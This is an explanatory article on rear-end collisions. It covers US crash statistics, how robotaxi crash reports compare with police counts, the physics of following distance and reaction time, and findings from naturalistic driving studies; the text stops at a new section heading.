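# Rear-end collisions, tailgating and automated vehicles that keep longer following distances

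## Rear-end collisions: definitions, numbers and how crashes are counted

A rear-end collision, or front-to-rear crash, is a road crash in which the front of one vehicle hits the rear of another that is stopped or travelling in the same direction. Rear-end collisions are the most common kind of collision between vehicles in the United States, where police recorded about 1.75 million in 2023, but they rarely kill anyone. Many happen because a driver follows too closely or looks away from the road. Automated vehicles, such as the driverless taxis operating in several American cities, usually leave more room and brake earlier, so they rarely hit the car ahead, though human drivers still hit them from behind.

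Three claims about these vehicles need separate evidence, though people often combine them: that they cause fewer rear-end collisions, that other drivers hit them from behind less often, and that their longer following distances are the reason. Much of that evidence depends on which events were counted as crashes.

### Terms

The striking vehicle is the one behind, and the struck vehicle is the one ahead. Every two-vehicle rear-end collision has exactly one of each, so if everyone in a city drove alike, drivers would strike and be struck at the same rate per mile. A fleet whose two rates differ is striking other vehicles or being struck at an unusual rate.

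Following distance is easiest to compare in seconds, as a time gap: the time the following vehicle needs, at its present speed, to reach the point where the rear of the vehicle ahead is now. At 65 mph a car covers about 95 feet each second, so a driver following at 95 feet has a time gap of about one second. Tailgating means following too closely to react and brake in time if the vehicle ahead brakes hard. A common cut-off is a time gap of one second.

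An automated vehicle does all the driving within set conditions, such as a mapped city in ordinary weather, while driver assistance helps a human who remains responsible. SAE International, an engineering body, classes driver assistance as Levels 1 and 2 and automated driving as Levels 3 to 5. Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021) lists adaptive cruise control, which holds a set time gap to the vehicle ahead, among the common features of Level 2 cars. A car on adaptive cruise control therefore still counts as human-driven. Most of the crash data on automated vehicles concern Level 4 robotaxis, some in testing with a safety driver behind the wheel and some operating with nobody in the driver's seat.

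For its statistics, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, defines a rear-end collision as one in which a vehicle collides with the rear of another (*Glossary*, 2025). It classifies each crash by the first event that caused injury or damage, so if a car scrapes the one beside it and then runs into the vehicle ahead, NHTSA counts the crash as a sideswipe. A stalled car in a traffic lane is still "in transport" and can be the struck vehicle in a rear-end collision. NHTSA counts crashes into parked vehicles separately, and there were about 323,000 of them in 2023.

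### How common and how deadly

NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts 2023* breaks down the year's 6.1 million police-reported crashes by manner of collision. The last column here is calculated from the agency's counts.

| Type of crash, US, 2023 | All crashes | Injury crashes | Fatal crashes | Fatal crashes per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 1,748,481 (28.5%) | 461,282 (27.2%) | 2,701 (7.2%) | 1.5 |
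| Angle | 1,393,852 (22.7%) | 498,210 (29.4%) | 7,044 (18.7%) | 5.1 |
| Sideswipe | 906,826 (14.8%) | 126,990 (7.5%) | 967 (2.6%) | 1.1 |
| Head-on | 174,842 (2.8%) | 87,363 (5.1%) | 4,230 (11.2%) | 24.2 |
| All collisions between moving vehicles | 4,284,704 (69.8%) | 1,180,091 (69.5%) | 15,117 (40.1%) | 3.5 |
| All crashes | 6,138,359 | 1,697,252 | 37,654 | 6.1 |

The fatal crash figures are a full count. The others are estimates from a sample of police reports, so their last digits are unreliable. The term "injury crash" is also broad, and includes crashes where a driver only complains of a sore neck as well as those where a driver leaves on a stretcher.

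According to NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), police-reported crashes rose 0.7 percent in 2024 to 6.18 million, a change within sampling error, and fatal crashes fell 3.9 percent to 36,297. The law firm Omega Law ranked that year's fatal crashes by type and counted 2,603 of them, or 7.17 percent, as rear-end.

Rear-end collisions are frequent because drivers in traffic nearly always have a car ahead of them, and that car often stops at red lights and in queues. Drivers meet oncoming traffic only on some roads and crossing traffic only at junctions. In NHTSA's data for crashes that caused only property damage, "stopped in roadway" is the second most common thing a vehicle was doing before the crash, after going straight.

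Rear-end collisions are seldom fatal because both vehicles are moving in the same direction, so they hit at only the difference between their speeds. If a car going 40 mph runs into the back of a car of equal weight going 25 mph, they close at 15 mph, and if they stay together after the impact, each changes speed by 7.5 mph. If the same two cars meet head-on, they close at 65 mph and each changes speed by 32.5 mph. The energy that crushes metal rises with the square of the closing speed, so it is about nineteen times as great in the head-on crash. Rear-end collisions lose this advantage when the difference in speed is large, as when a car at motorway speed reaches the tail of a stationary queue.

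An article in The Eagle, citing the National Safety Council, a non-profit safety organisation, puts rear-end collisions at about 40 percent of crashes, 39 percent of those with injuries and 18 percent of fatal ones. These figures are much higher than the federal percentages because they cover only collisions between vehicles, while the federal percentages cover all crashes, including those in which a car overturns or hits a tree, deer or pedestrian. As shares of collisions between vehicles, the federal counts come to 40.8, 39.1 and 17.9 percent, so the two sets of figures agree.

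The choice of which crashes to count matters most for deaths. Counting only collisions between vehicles removes about 30 percent of all crashes but 60 percent of fatal ones, which raises the rear-end share of fatal crashes from 7 to 18 percent. The National Safety Council and NHTSA use somewhat different criteria, so their absolute numbers match less closely. For 2024, the Council gives 42,789 deaths and 4.9 million medically consulted injuries, while NHTSA gives 39,254 deaths and 2.42 million people injured.

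### Heavy trucks

In Texas from 2017 to 2021, 1.8 percent of all rear-end crashes killed or seriously injured someone, compared with 4.8 percent of those involving a heavy truck, according to Texas A&M Transportation Institute's *Safety in Sight*. When a truck hit a passenger car from behind, the share was 2.3 percent. When a passenger car hit a truck from behind, it was 6.9 percent overall and 12.6 percent on rural roads.

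Hitting the truck is worse than being hit by it, probably in part because a trailer's height can let the front of a car slide underneath before the crumple zone absorbs the impact. Almost half of the Texas truck crashes happened on freeways, but the most severe ones were on two-lane and undivided roads.

Nationally, 22.8 percent of the large trucks in fatal crashes in 2020 were in front-to-rear collisions, according to *Large Trucks in Crashes by Manner of Collision and Crash Severity, 2020*, a table from the federal truck safety agency, FMCSA. This is a share of trucks, not crashes, so it is not exactly comparable with the 7 percent for traffic as a whole, but the gap is far too wide for that difference to explain.

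### Three ways to count a crash

All the national figures above rest on police reports. They include a crash only if somebody reported it and it happened on a road open to the public; NHTSA's *Summary of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes* (2025) excludes some parking lots and driveways. The states also set different damage thresholds for reporting a crash. The threshold was $300 in Arizona and $1,000 in California and Texas in the data that Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used in *Rise of the machines* to compare robotaxis with human drivers. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US insurers fund.

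A much wider count includes any contact, however minor. Since 2014, California has required companies that test automated vehicles to report all such contact, and federal rules required much the same from 2021 to 2025. The resulting reports include many events that private drivers would be unlikely to report, such as a robotaxi scraping its underside while turning into a parking lot and others being hit by a parking gate arm.

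The narrowest count includes only crashes with a serious outcome, usually an injury or an airbag deployment. These crashes are easy to identify in both kinds of record, and people report them more reliably. But the sample is small, and very small for rear-end collisions, most of which injure nobody. Robotaxi injury counts also depend on how often the cars are empty, since an empty car has no occupants to injure. Of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues judged serious enough for a police report, 31 involved an empty car. Airbag counts depend less on who was aboard.

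According to Teoh and colleagues, a federal study of crash costs found that more than half of all crashes in 2019 went unreported to police, as did about a third of those with an injury. Police recorded 6.76 million crashes that year, so the study's estimate implies a true total above 13.5 million. A Colorado Department of Transportation notice lists consumer surveys and in-car observation among its sources for unreported crashes. Earlier federal estimates came from telephone surveys and were lower. NHTSA put the unreported share at 47 percent in 1981 and at about 30 percent in a survey it completed in 2010, in which people described 2,299 crashes. Some of the difference probably comes from the method, since telephone surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. The surveys all found that most unreported crashes damage only property, and a bump in a queue is a typical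 example.

### The Standing General Order

Most of the recent crash data on automated vehicles in the United States exist because of a federal rule, NHTSA's Standing General Order. NHTSA issued it in June 2021, and the *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) replaced the original that August. The Order requires companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system was engaged within 30 seconds of the impact. Until mid-2025, reportable crashes included almost any physical contact, however slight.

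NHTSA collected these files to find defects, not to produce statistics, and several companies often had to report the same event. Teoh and colleagues found that 1,692 records for July 2021 to December 2024 described 977 separate incidents. They excluded about a quarter of those incidents because the event was not on a public road, a human was driving, or what happened did not amount to a crash. NHTSA also does not collect mileage under the Order. Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator, publishes its driverless miles voluntarily, but other companies release little or no mileage data, so almost every published crash rate for driverless cars is for Waymo.

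A third amendment took effect on 16 June 2025. Companies must still report any crash in which someone is killed or taken to hospital, a pedestrian or cyclist is hit, an airbag deploys or a vehicle needs towing. Less serious crashes are now subject to a damage threshold, which is $1,000 according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025). The amendment also ended most duplicate reports, according to a 2026 NHTSA notice.

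This change affects rear-end collision counts unevenly. Under the interpretation in *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, a commentary by the law firm Sidley, a company no longer has to report that another vehicle hit its automated vehicle, such as in a light tap from behind at a traffic light, if the damage is under $1,000 and nothing else serious followed. Counts of struck automated vehicles should therefore fall after June 2025 even if human drivers hit them as often as before, and an unadjusted graph that spans that date will show an improvement that did not happen on the road.

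### What happens when the counts do not match

Waymo's figures show how misleading it can be to compare crashes counted in different ways. From July 2021 to December 2024, its driverless cars had 372 contacts on public roads in the Standing General Order files over about 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million miles. Over roughly the same period and in the same areas, excluding freeways, human drivers had 4.06 police-reported crash involvements per million miles. Dividing 7.4 by 4.06 gives a rate ratio (the automated vehicles' crash rate over the human benchmark) of 1.8, which makes the robotaxis appear to crash nearly twice as often as people do.

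But the 7.4 figure includes every scrape, while the 4.06 figure includes only crashes reported to police. Teoh and colleagues read the company's account of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it, disregarding the expensive sensors and the company name on the vehicle. At most 64 of the 372 incidents met that standard, which is 1.28 per million miles, or 68 percent below the human rate (a ratio of 0.32). The proportion was similar for rear-end collisions across all companies, with and without safety drivers, where 53 of 262 possibly warranted a police report.

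The count of 64 depends on the researchers' judgement of accounts that the companies wrote and partly redacted. The researchers counted doubtful cases as reportable, which works against the robotaxis, and these make up 39 of the 64. Their one outside check was whether the files mentioned police involvement. In the full sample of Level 4 crashes, the files did so for 68 percent of the crashes marked reportable, 42 percent of the doubtful ones and 16 percent of the rest, roughly the order one would expect if the classifications were sound.

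Researchers can also close the gap by adding unreported crashes to the human rate. If police miss more than half of crashes, the human rate is above 8.1 per million miles, which is higher than the robotaxis' 7.4. Several studies have used more careful versions of this method. It assumes that the crashes human drivers don't report resemble the ones a robotaxi company must report. But such a company must report even a brush with a gate arm, so its count probably includes more minor contacts.

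## How gap, reaction time and braking decide whether two cars collide

When the car ahead brakes hard, the car behind continues at full speed until its driver reacts and brakes. The car ahead also moves forward while it brakes, so the car behind needs a gap equal to its own total stopping distance minus the distance the car ahead covers.

### The safe-distance equation

Suppose a leader brakes to a standstill and a follower does the same after a delay. The follower stops short of the leader if the gap between them, at the moment the leader begins to brake, is at least

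d = vT + v²/2b − u²/2c

Here v is the follower's speed, T its driver's reaction time and b its braking rate, while u and c are the leader's speed and braking rate. The first term is the distance the follower covers before its brakes take hold. The other two are braking distances, which depend on the square of the speed, so doubling a car's speed quadruples its braking distance.

If the two cars have the same speed and the same brakes, the braking distances cancel and leave d = vT. Dividing by the speed shows that the time gap must be at least as long as the reaction time. *A Study of the Minimum Safe Distance* (2020), which models a human driver behind a driverless car, reaches the same result for equal speeds. The car-following model in *Provably safe and human-like car-following behaviors* (2025) also starts from a reaction time and the projected braking distances of both cars. Some automated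 vehicles use a version of the equation to choose their following distance.

### Two cars at 30 metres per second

Two cars are travelling at 30 m/s (67 mph), and each can brake at 7 m/s², a hard stop on a dry road. The leader brakes to a stop, and the follower's driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. The follower covers 45 m in that time. Each car needs 64 m to stop once it starts braking, so a gap of 45 m is just enough to avoid a collision.

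Now suppose the follower is 21 m behind, a time gap of 0.7 seconds. For the first 1.5 seconds only the leader is slowing, and the gap shrinks to about 13 m. By then the leader is down to 19.5 m/s and the follower is still at 30 m/s. The follower then starts to brake, but it keeps closing at 10.5 m/s and uses up the remaining gap in another 1.25 seconds. The cars collide 2.75 seconds after the leader braked, with the leader at 10.75 m/s and the follower at 21.25 m/s.

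The closing speed of 10.5 m/s is the braking rate times the reaction time, 7 m/s² × 1.5 s. While the follower's driver is reacting, the leader slows by 7 m/s every second and the follower stays at the same speed, so the closing speed grows by 7 m/s every second. Once both cars are braking equally hard, the closing speed stays constant until the leader stops.

With these numbers, any starting gap between about 8 m and 37 m ends in a collision at the same 10.5 m/s. A driver following at 0.7 seconds would also hit the leader at 10.5 m/s if both cars started at 15 m/s instead of 30. Over a wide range, then, the gap affects whether the cars collide but not how hard, which depends on the reaction time.

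### Changing one factor at a time

Each row of the next table changes one part of the example. The last column gives the speed at which the follower hits the leader, starting from a gap of 60 m, which is two seconds at 30 m/s.

| Change to the example | Gap needed | As a time gap | Impact speed from 60 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 m | 1.5 s | No impact |
| Leader already stationary | 109 m | 3.6 s | 26.3 m/s |
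| Follower brakes at only 5 m/s² | 71 m | 2.4 s | 10.3 m/s |
| Both cars brake at only 3.5 m/s² | 45 m | 1.5 s | No impact |
| Follower alone brakes at only 3.5 m/s² | 109 m | 3.6 s | 18.6 m/s |
| Reaction takes 2.5 s | 75 m | 2.5 s | 14.5 m/s |
| Follower at 33 m/s, leader at 30 m/s | 63 m | 1.9 s | 6.5 m/s |
| Both cars at 40 m/s | 60 m | 1.5 s | No impact, no room to spare |
| Leader brakes at only 3 m/s² | 6 m | 0.2 s | No impact |

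A stationary leader is the worst case because it has no braking distance to add to the room the follower has to stop. Drivers meet this situation at the tail of a queue, or when the car ahead swerves away and reveals a stopped vehicle. A driver travelling at 30 m/s who starts reacting 60 m away covers 45 m before braking, and the remaining 15 m is only enough to slow the car to 26.3 m/s.

A loaded truck might brake at 5 m/s² behind a car braking at 7 m/s². Because the truck slows more gradually, it keeps closing on the car until it stops, and its driver needs a gap of 71 m to avoid a collision.

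According to the Highway Code's *Driving in adverse weather conditions (226 to 237)*, part of the official British rules of the road, stopping distances at least double in the wet. But if both cars lose half their grip, both braking distances double and still cancel out, so the necessary gap stays at 45 m. The danger on a wet road comes from unequal tyres and from stationary obstacles. A follower whose worn tyres have half the leader's grip needs a gap of 109 m.

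A glance away from the road delays braking. For each extra second of delay, the following car travels another 30 m and the closing speed rises by 7 m/s. With a 2.5-second delay and the tailgater's 21 m gap, the cars collide after 2.45 seconds at a closing speed of 17 m/s, before the following driver has touched the brake.

Higher speed increases the gap needed most when only the follower is going faster. If both cars speed up, the follower needs a longer gap in metres but not necessarily in seconds. A follower going 3 m/s faster than the leader needs 18 m more than one matching the leader's speed, mostly because of the extra braking distance.

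The bottom row shows why people can follow closely for years without hitting anyone. Drivers seldom brake at 7 m/s², and 3 m/s² is about the upper end of everyday braking. A follower who can brake harder than the leader makes up for starting to brake later, so a tailgater at 21 m would have 15 m to spare. The equation fails here because it compares only where the cars stop. These cars come closest while both are still moving, and the 6 m figure is calculated from that moment.

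### Time to collision

Time to collision is the time left before contact if neither vehicle changes speed. It equals the gap divided by the closing speed. Unlike the time gap, it depends on the speeds of both vehicles, and the two measures are equal only when the vehicle ahead is stationary.

At matched speeds the closing speed is zero, and the time to collision is infinite however small the gap. A driver 5 m behind a truck at motorway speed has an infinite time to collision for as long as the truck holds its speed. The collision described above began in the same way:

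| Seconds after leader brakes | Leader's speed | Follower's speed | Gap | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 m/s | 30 m/s | 21.0 m | Infinite |
| 0.5 | 26.5 m/s | 30 m/s | 20.1 m | 5.75 s |
| 1.0 | 23 m/s | 30 m/s | 17.5 m | 2.5 s |
| 1.5 | 19.5 m/s | 30 m/s | 13.1 m | 1.25 s |
| 2.0 | 16 m/s | 26.5 m/s | 7.9 m | 0.75 s |
| 2.75 | 10.75 m/s | 21.25 m/s | 0 | 0 |

Before the follower's driver responds, the time to collision falls from infinity to 1.25 seconds. It describes only the present motion of the two cars, so it doesn't account for what the leader might do next. The time gap accounts for possible braking by the leader, since it limits how late the follower can react.

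Headway, the spacing in time between vehicles, and time to collision can disagree about the same traffic. Mamdoohi, Zavareh and colleagues compared the two measures in *Comparative Analysis of Safety Performance Indicators Based on Inductive Loop Detector Data*, using sensors buried in the road. They found a considerable number of events that were risky by headway but safe by time to collision. A third measure, which compares the available distance with the distance needed to stop, also flagged almost every conflict that time to collision had flagged. A count of near misses based on time to collision alone will therefore leave out most steady tailgating.

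### How long drivers take to react

The National Academies' *Diagnostic Assessment and Countermeasure Selection* (2024), a handbook for American road safety staff, divides a driver's reaction into detection, identification, decision and response. Reaction time usually runs from when the hazard enters the driver's view to when the driver begins to press the brake or turn the wheel.

Engineers long looked for one typical reaction time for each kind of event. The best-known values, from a review published in 2000, are 0.70 to 0.75 seconds for an event the driver fully expects, 1.25 seconds for a common but unexpected one such as the brake lights of the car ahead, and 1.5 seconds for a surprise such as something suddenly entering the driver's path.

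In the simulator experiment reported in *EEG-based emergency braking intention detection during simulated driving*, ten people took an average of 0.76 seconds to reach the brake pedal after the brake lights of the car ahead came on. One response in twenty took longer than about 1.03 seconds, and the slowest took 1.49. The participants knew that the experiment was testing emergency braking, so their times are closer to a lower limit than to reaction times in ordinary driving. *Event-Based Safety Indicator Analysis* puts the average under normal driving conditions at roughly 1.25 to 1.5 seconds. It also cites the 2.5 seconds that American road designers assume, a deliberately cautious allowance for slow drivers and unexpected hazards.

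Drivers' response times depend on the time gap as well as on surprise. In published experiments where the lead vehicle braked, average response times ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and the time gap when braking began accounted for 88 percent of the variation between studies. Individual simulator studies differ even more. In one, drivers already closing at 32 km/h on a leader 1.3 seconds ahead responded to its hard braking in 1.04 seconds on average. In another, drivers following at 90 km/h with a 2.5-second gap took 3.16 seconds, although the leader braked nearly as hard. In *Modeling road user response timing in naturalistic traffic conflicts*, Engström, Liu and colleagues argue that a fixed perception-response time cannot describe such results, because the response depends on the situation as well as on the driver.

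The farther back a driver follows, the longer it takes to see how hard the car ahead is braking. Brake lights show that the car is braking but not how hard. The driver judges that from looming, the growth of the car's image on the retina, and the image of a distant car grows very slowly. Drivers are commonly assumed to miss growth below about 0.005 radians per second. At that threshold, if a car 1.8 m wide brakes at 7 m/s², the driver behind can see the gap closing after about 0.2 seconds at 21 m, 0.7 seconds at 45 m and 1.2 seconds at 60 m.

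*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) builds this limit into a computer model of a driver. In one run, with both cars at 15 m/s and a 1.5-second gap, the simulated driver took 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, another 0.6 to build up enough evidence to abandon the current plan, and 0.2 to move a foot between the pedals, for a total of 1.4 seconds. The model's response times rose with the time gap much as human ones do, but levelled off at about one second for gaps below 1.5 seconds. It collided only at the shortest gap tested, half a second. Nobody has yet compared that last prediction with human drivers, because the published data do not cover such short gaps. Four of the seven authors work for Waymo, which judges its own cars against models of human drivers.

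In *A farewell to brake reaction times?*, Markkula, Engström and colleagues (2016) analysed 116 rear-end crashes and 241 near-crashes recorded in real traffic by cameras and sensors in cars, trucks and buses. They measured urgency by how fast the image of the vehicle ahead grew relative to its size, which is roughly one divided by the time to collision. Drivers typically began to brake within a second of when this rate reached 0.2 per second, or a time to collision of about five seconds.

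The clearest cases were the 142 in which the threat had already passed this level when the driver looked back at the road. In all but one, the driver braked within a second, and the average was 0.42 seconds. Among 122 drivers who were looking ahead as the threat developed, 80 braked within a second of it reaching this level, 20 braked earlier and 22 later. The lead vehicle's brake lights could not have prompted most of these drivers to brake, because in 59 percent of the events the lights were on the whole time.

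The sample contains only crashes and near-crashes, so it leaves out drivers who noticed early and slowed gently, a problem Markkula and colleagues discuss. It therefore probably overstates how long an attentive driver waits before braking. Researchers also disagree about whether drivers brake at a fixed trigger. The literature review in *Kinematic Discriminants of Deceleration Behavior Modes in Car-Following* (2026) describes a simulator study in which drivers did not brake at any constant time to collision or level of looming. They seemed to brake once enough evidence had accumulated, which would also make them react faster in urgent cases. The two accounts predict similar timing when the lead car brakes hard, and differ more when it slows gradually.

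A driver's reaction time also depends on whether they can see a reason for the leader to slow. Someone approaching a red light behind another car expects brake lights and may already be lifting off the accelerator. In simulator experiments, drivers reacted sooner when the surroundings or the leader's earlier behaviour suggested that it would brake. In one experiment they also dropped back beforehand, but in another they kept the same distance. A follower has no such warning when the leader brakes hard on an open road for something the follower cannot see.

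Reaction time grows with the gap, which weakens the simple rule that the time gap must exceed the reaction time. Suppose a driver ignores the brake lights and starts braking half a second after the time to collision drops to five seconds. In the example at 30 m/s, the driver then takes 1.07 seconds to respond from a gap of 21 m, 1.65 seconds from 45 m and 1.99 seconds from 60 m. Moving back from 45 m to 60 m adds 15 m of room, but the car covers about 10 m of that during the extra 0.34 seconds before braking. At 60 m the driver just avoids the collision, but the longer gap helps less than it would if the reaction time were fixed.

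Drivers who brake late can recover some of the lost time by braking harder, until the tyres reach their limit. In the simulator study *The effect of an occlusion-induced delay on braking behavior in critical situations*, blocking drivers' view made them brake late. They compensated by braking harder, but in the most urgent condition most of them hit the car ahead because their own car could not slow any faster.

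### The two-second rule

Rule 126 of the Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders* sets a gap of at least two seconds on high-speed roads and in tunnels with reduced visibility. Drivers should at least double it on wet roads and may need up to ten times as much on ice. A driver can measure the gap by watching the vehicle ahead pass a lamppost and counting the seconds until their own car reaches it. Oxfordshire County Council suggests reciting "Only a fool breaks the two-second rule", which takes about two seconds.

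The two-second rule mainly allows for reaction time. If both cars travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, a two-second gap is enough at any speed for a driver who reacts within two seconds. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds has half a second to spare, but can lose some of that margin by braking gradually. Markkula and colleagues found that drivers build up their braking gradually, and faster when the situation is more urgent. If the follower takes one second longer than the leader to reach full braking, the effect is much the same as reacting half a second later, which uses up the margin.

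At motorway speed, a two-second gap is much shorter than the full stopping distance. Oxfordshire County Council gives the official stopping distance as 53 m at 50 mph and 96 m at 70 mph, while a two-second gap is 45 m and 63 m. The Highway Code rule that sets out the two-second gap also tells drivers never to get closer than the overall stopping distance. A driver who keeps only a two-second gap at 70 mph is relying on the vehicle ahead also needing some distance to stop.

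The official stopping distances may be too short. They assume a reaction time of 0.67 seconds, according to Brake, a British road safety charity. Brake asked the research company TRL to review the evidence, and TRL concluded in 2017 that the average is 1.5 seconds. The longer reaction time adds 11 m to the stopping distance at 30 mph and 25 m at 70 mph. The total at 70 mph is then about 121 m, or nearly four seconds of travel.

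A two-second gap is therefore enough for an alert driver behind a similar car that brakes normally, even very hard. It is too short if the leader hits something and stops almost at once, if the follower is closing on slower traffic, or if the follower's brakes or tyres are much worse than the leader's. The Highway Code sets a four-second gap for large vehicles in tunnels. On a wet road, doubling the gap gives 120 m at 30 m/s, slightly more than the 109 m that the follower with half the leader's grip needed in the table. The two-second rule does not allow for a long glance away or for another driver pulling into the gap and halving it. It also covers only the vehicle ahead, so a driver who stops in time may still be hit from behind.

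## Why human drivers hit the car ahead: tailgating, inattention and aggression

A driver who watches the road and keeps a two-second gap can stop behind almost any car that brakes normally. Drivers who hit the car ahead have usually either followed so closely that even an alert person could not brake in time, or left a reasonable gap but looked away at the wrong moment. Some drivers tailgate deliberately to make the driver ahead speed up or move over.

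Crash statistics often mix tailgating, inattention and aggression, because an officer can record any of them as "following too closely." A crash can also have more than one of these causes, as when a driver 0.8 seconds behind the car ahead turns to speak to a passenger. Telling the causes apart requires a record of the seconds before the impact, which police rarely have.

### What cameras recorded in 100 cars

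In the early 2000s the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute ran the first large naturalistic driving study, recording ordinary drivers around Washington, DC, for about a year with no special instructions and no experimenter in the car. Virginia Tech's *100-car Naturalistic Driving Study tracks drivers for a year* (2005) reports that the study covered 241 drivers, about two million miles and more than 42,000 hours, with five channels of video in each car. The cameras recorded 15 crashes that were reported to the police and 67 that were not.

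Lee, Llaneras and colleagues (2007), in *Analyses of Rear-End Crashes and Near-Crashes*, identified 7,024 rear-end events in these recordings. Only 27 were crashes, meaning any contact at any speed. Another 450 were near-crashes, in which a driver had to brake or swerve almost as hard as the vehicle could. The remaining 6,547 were "incidents", milder than a near-crash but still outside that driver's normal range. In 15 of the crashes the participant hit the car ahead, and in the other 12 another driver hit the participant from behind.

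The 15 crashes in which the driver hit the car ahead had little in common with the usual picture of tailgating. In 14 of them, the car ahead had already stopped, and it was not still braking in any of the 15. Thirteen of the drivers were distracted, one was not, and the video did not show whether the last one was. Seven drivers neither braked nor steered before the impact.

Drivers who crashed had their eyes off the road for an average of 3.0 seconds after the brake lights of the car ahead came on, compared with 1.0 second in near-crashes and 0.9 seconds in incidents. Crashes and near-crashes were similar on most other measures, so Lee and colleagues concluded that where the driver was looking best predicted whether a near-crash became a crash.

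Four of the 13 distracted drivers were doing something that is part of driving, with three looking out of the left window and one checking the left mirror. Two were eating or drinking, two were lost in thought and one had a pet in the car. Both drivers who crashed while merging were occupied with the merge, a familiar kind of crash in which the driver looks over a shoulder for a space while the car in front stops. None of the 13 was using a phone, although phones accounted for 31 percent of the distracted incidents in the study, which predates smartphones.

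About 40 percent of the drivers who crashed were looking ahead when the brake lights of the car in front came on, but they often then looked away. Many of them were in stop-and-go traffic, where the lights had already come on and gone off many times without consequence.

A separate summary by Virginia Tech (2005) has the most direct evidence on tailgating. In 12 of the 14 crashes in which the driver struck the car ahead (86 percent), the time gap at the onset of the event was longer than two seconds. Most of these drivers therefore seem to have been following the two-second rule moments before the crash. But 14 crashes is a very small sample, and most happened at low speed, where two seconds is only a few car lengths.

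### How often the car ahead had already stopped

In larger samples, too, the struck vehicle has usually stopped before the impact. Knipling, Mironer and colleagues (1993) report in *Assessment of IVHS Countermeasures for Collision Avoidance* that police in the United States recorded about 1.05 million rear-end crashes into a stationary vehicle in 1990 and 0.47 million into a moving one, a stationary share of 69 percent.

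Knipling and colleagues, working for the federal road safety agency, also had crash reconstruction specialists review the files of 74 rear-end crashes from eight eastern states. The specialists used police reports, witness statements, scale diagrams and photographs to judge the cause for themselves instead of accepting the officer's version. They weighted the cases to represent the national mix of crashes. In the weighted sample, the vehicle ahead was stationary in 74.8 percent of crashes, typically for two to six seconds before impact. The following vehicle had often started several hundred feet back.

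In the crashes into stationary vehicles, the drivers were closing on an obstacle they had ample time to see. None of these crashes involved a close follower hitting a leader immediately after it braked sharply to a halt. Crashes into moving vehicles varied more. Sometimes the two vehicles had been travelling close together and the follower's reaction time decided the outcome, but in other cases the leader was slower or was braking gently for a turn.

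The specialists named inattention as a cause in 85.7 percent of the weighted sample. They defined it broadly, as any failure by a sober, conscious driver to notice or respond to the vehicle ahead. Following too closely was the primary cause in 7.1 percent and combined with inattention in another 19.4 percent, for a total of 26.5 percent.

These figures are sensitive to the weights. One driver who sneezed accounts for 7.9 percent of the national total, more than all six drivers whose main fault was following too closely combined. In the unweighted sample, close following played a part in 14 of the 74 crashes, or 19 percent.

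The worst crashes also tend to begin with a large difference in speed. According to *Factors that Influence Drivers' Responses to Slower-Moving or Stopped Lead Vehicles*, fatal rear-end crashes are most often associated with a vehicle traveling at 40 to 70 mph and closing at more than 30 mph on one that is slower or stopped. A tailgater travels at nearly the same speed as the car ahead, so the driver in this scenario has usually approached from a distance. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Rear-End Collision Prevention Technologies* covers nine severe rear-end collisions that killed 20 people and injured 181. In all nine, the following driver's perception of the traffic ahead was degraded.

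### Short glances at short gaps

A later and much larger naturalistic study, part of the second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2), found that close following played a bigger role. The National Academies' *Analysis of Naturalistic Driving Study Data* (2014) compares the seconds before rear-end crashes and near-crashes with matched stretches of ordinary driving, and reports the results as odds ratios. A ratio above 1 means that an activity was more common before crashes and near-crashes than in ordinary driving.

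Texting had an odds ratio of 5.6, with an uncertainty range of 2.2 to 14.5. Talking on a phone had a ratio of only 0.1, and no driver in the sample crashed during a call. The most likely explanation is that drivers on a call look mostly at the road, the windows and the mirrors, and are less likely to be doing something worse, such as texting. The result applies only to rear-end crashes, and a driver deep in conversation may still miss a red light.

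Where the driver was looking predicted risk better than what the driver was doing. In the typical crash, the driver looked away just before the gap began to close and did not look back until it was too late. Video showed that this often happened because the vehicle ahead hid a queue building up in front of it, so the road looked clear enough for the driver to glance away.

Most of these glances lasted less than two seconds. This is compatible with *The Impact of Driver Inattention on Near-Crash/Crash Risk* (Klauer, Dingus and colleagues, 2006), which found from the 100-Car data that glances totalling more than two seconds at least double the risk of a crash or near-crash. A long glance is more dangerous than a short one, but drivers take so many short glances that these produce most of the crashes.

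The danger of a short glance away from the road depends on the gap to the car ahead. Drivers in the SHRP 2 sample often followed closely and hardly lengthened the gap when they looked away. Those whose gap exceeded two seconds at the start of their last glance almost never crashed.

Reaction times may explain why the risk falls at a gap of around two seconds. As the previous section described, drivers who look back at the road and see the car ahead already looming brake about 0.4 seconds later on average. If the leader starts braking just as the follower begins a 1.5-second glance away, the follower therefore starts braking about 1.9 seconds after the leader. If both cars then brake equally hard to a stop, a gap of 1.9 seconds is just enough to avoid a collision. At a gap of one second, the same glance ends in a collision unless the leader brakes gently or starts late in the glance. With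 a three-second glance, even a two-second gap is too short.

This appears to conflict with the 100-Car study, in which most drivers who crashed had a gap of more than two seconds at the onset of the event. However, the two studies measured the gap at different moments. The onset was usually when the leader's brake lights came on, and some drivers looked away only after that, when the gap had already begun to shrink. The 100-Car drivers also looked away for unusually long, with nine of 14 looking away for more than two seconds after the brake lights came on. These differences could explain the conflict, though with 14 crashes it could also be due to chance.

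A substantial number of SHRP 2 drivers had a crash or near-crash without a badly timed glance away from the road. Some had watched the road for the entire 12 seconds beforehand. The analysts did not study this group in detail, but suggested short gaps, false expectations and poor braking as possible causes. If gaps too short even for an attentive driver are a common cause of crashes by themselves, such crashes should appear in this group.

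### How often drivers follow closely without crashing

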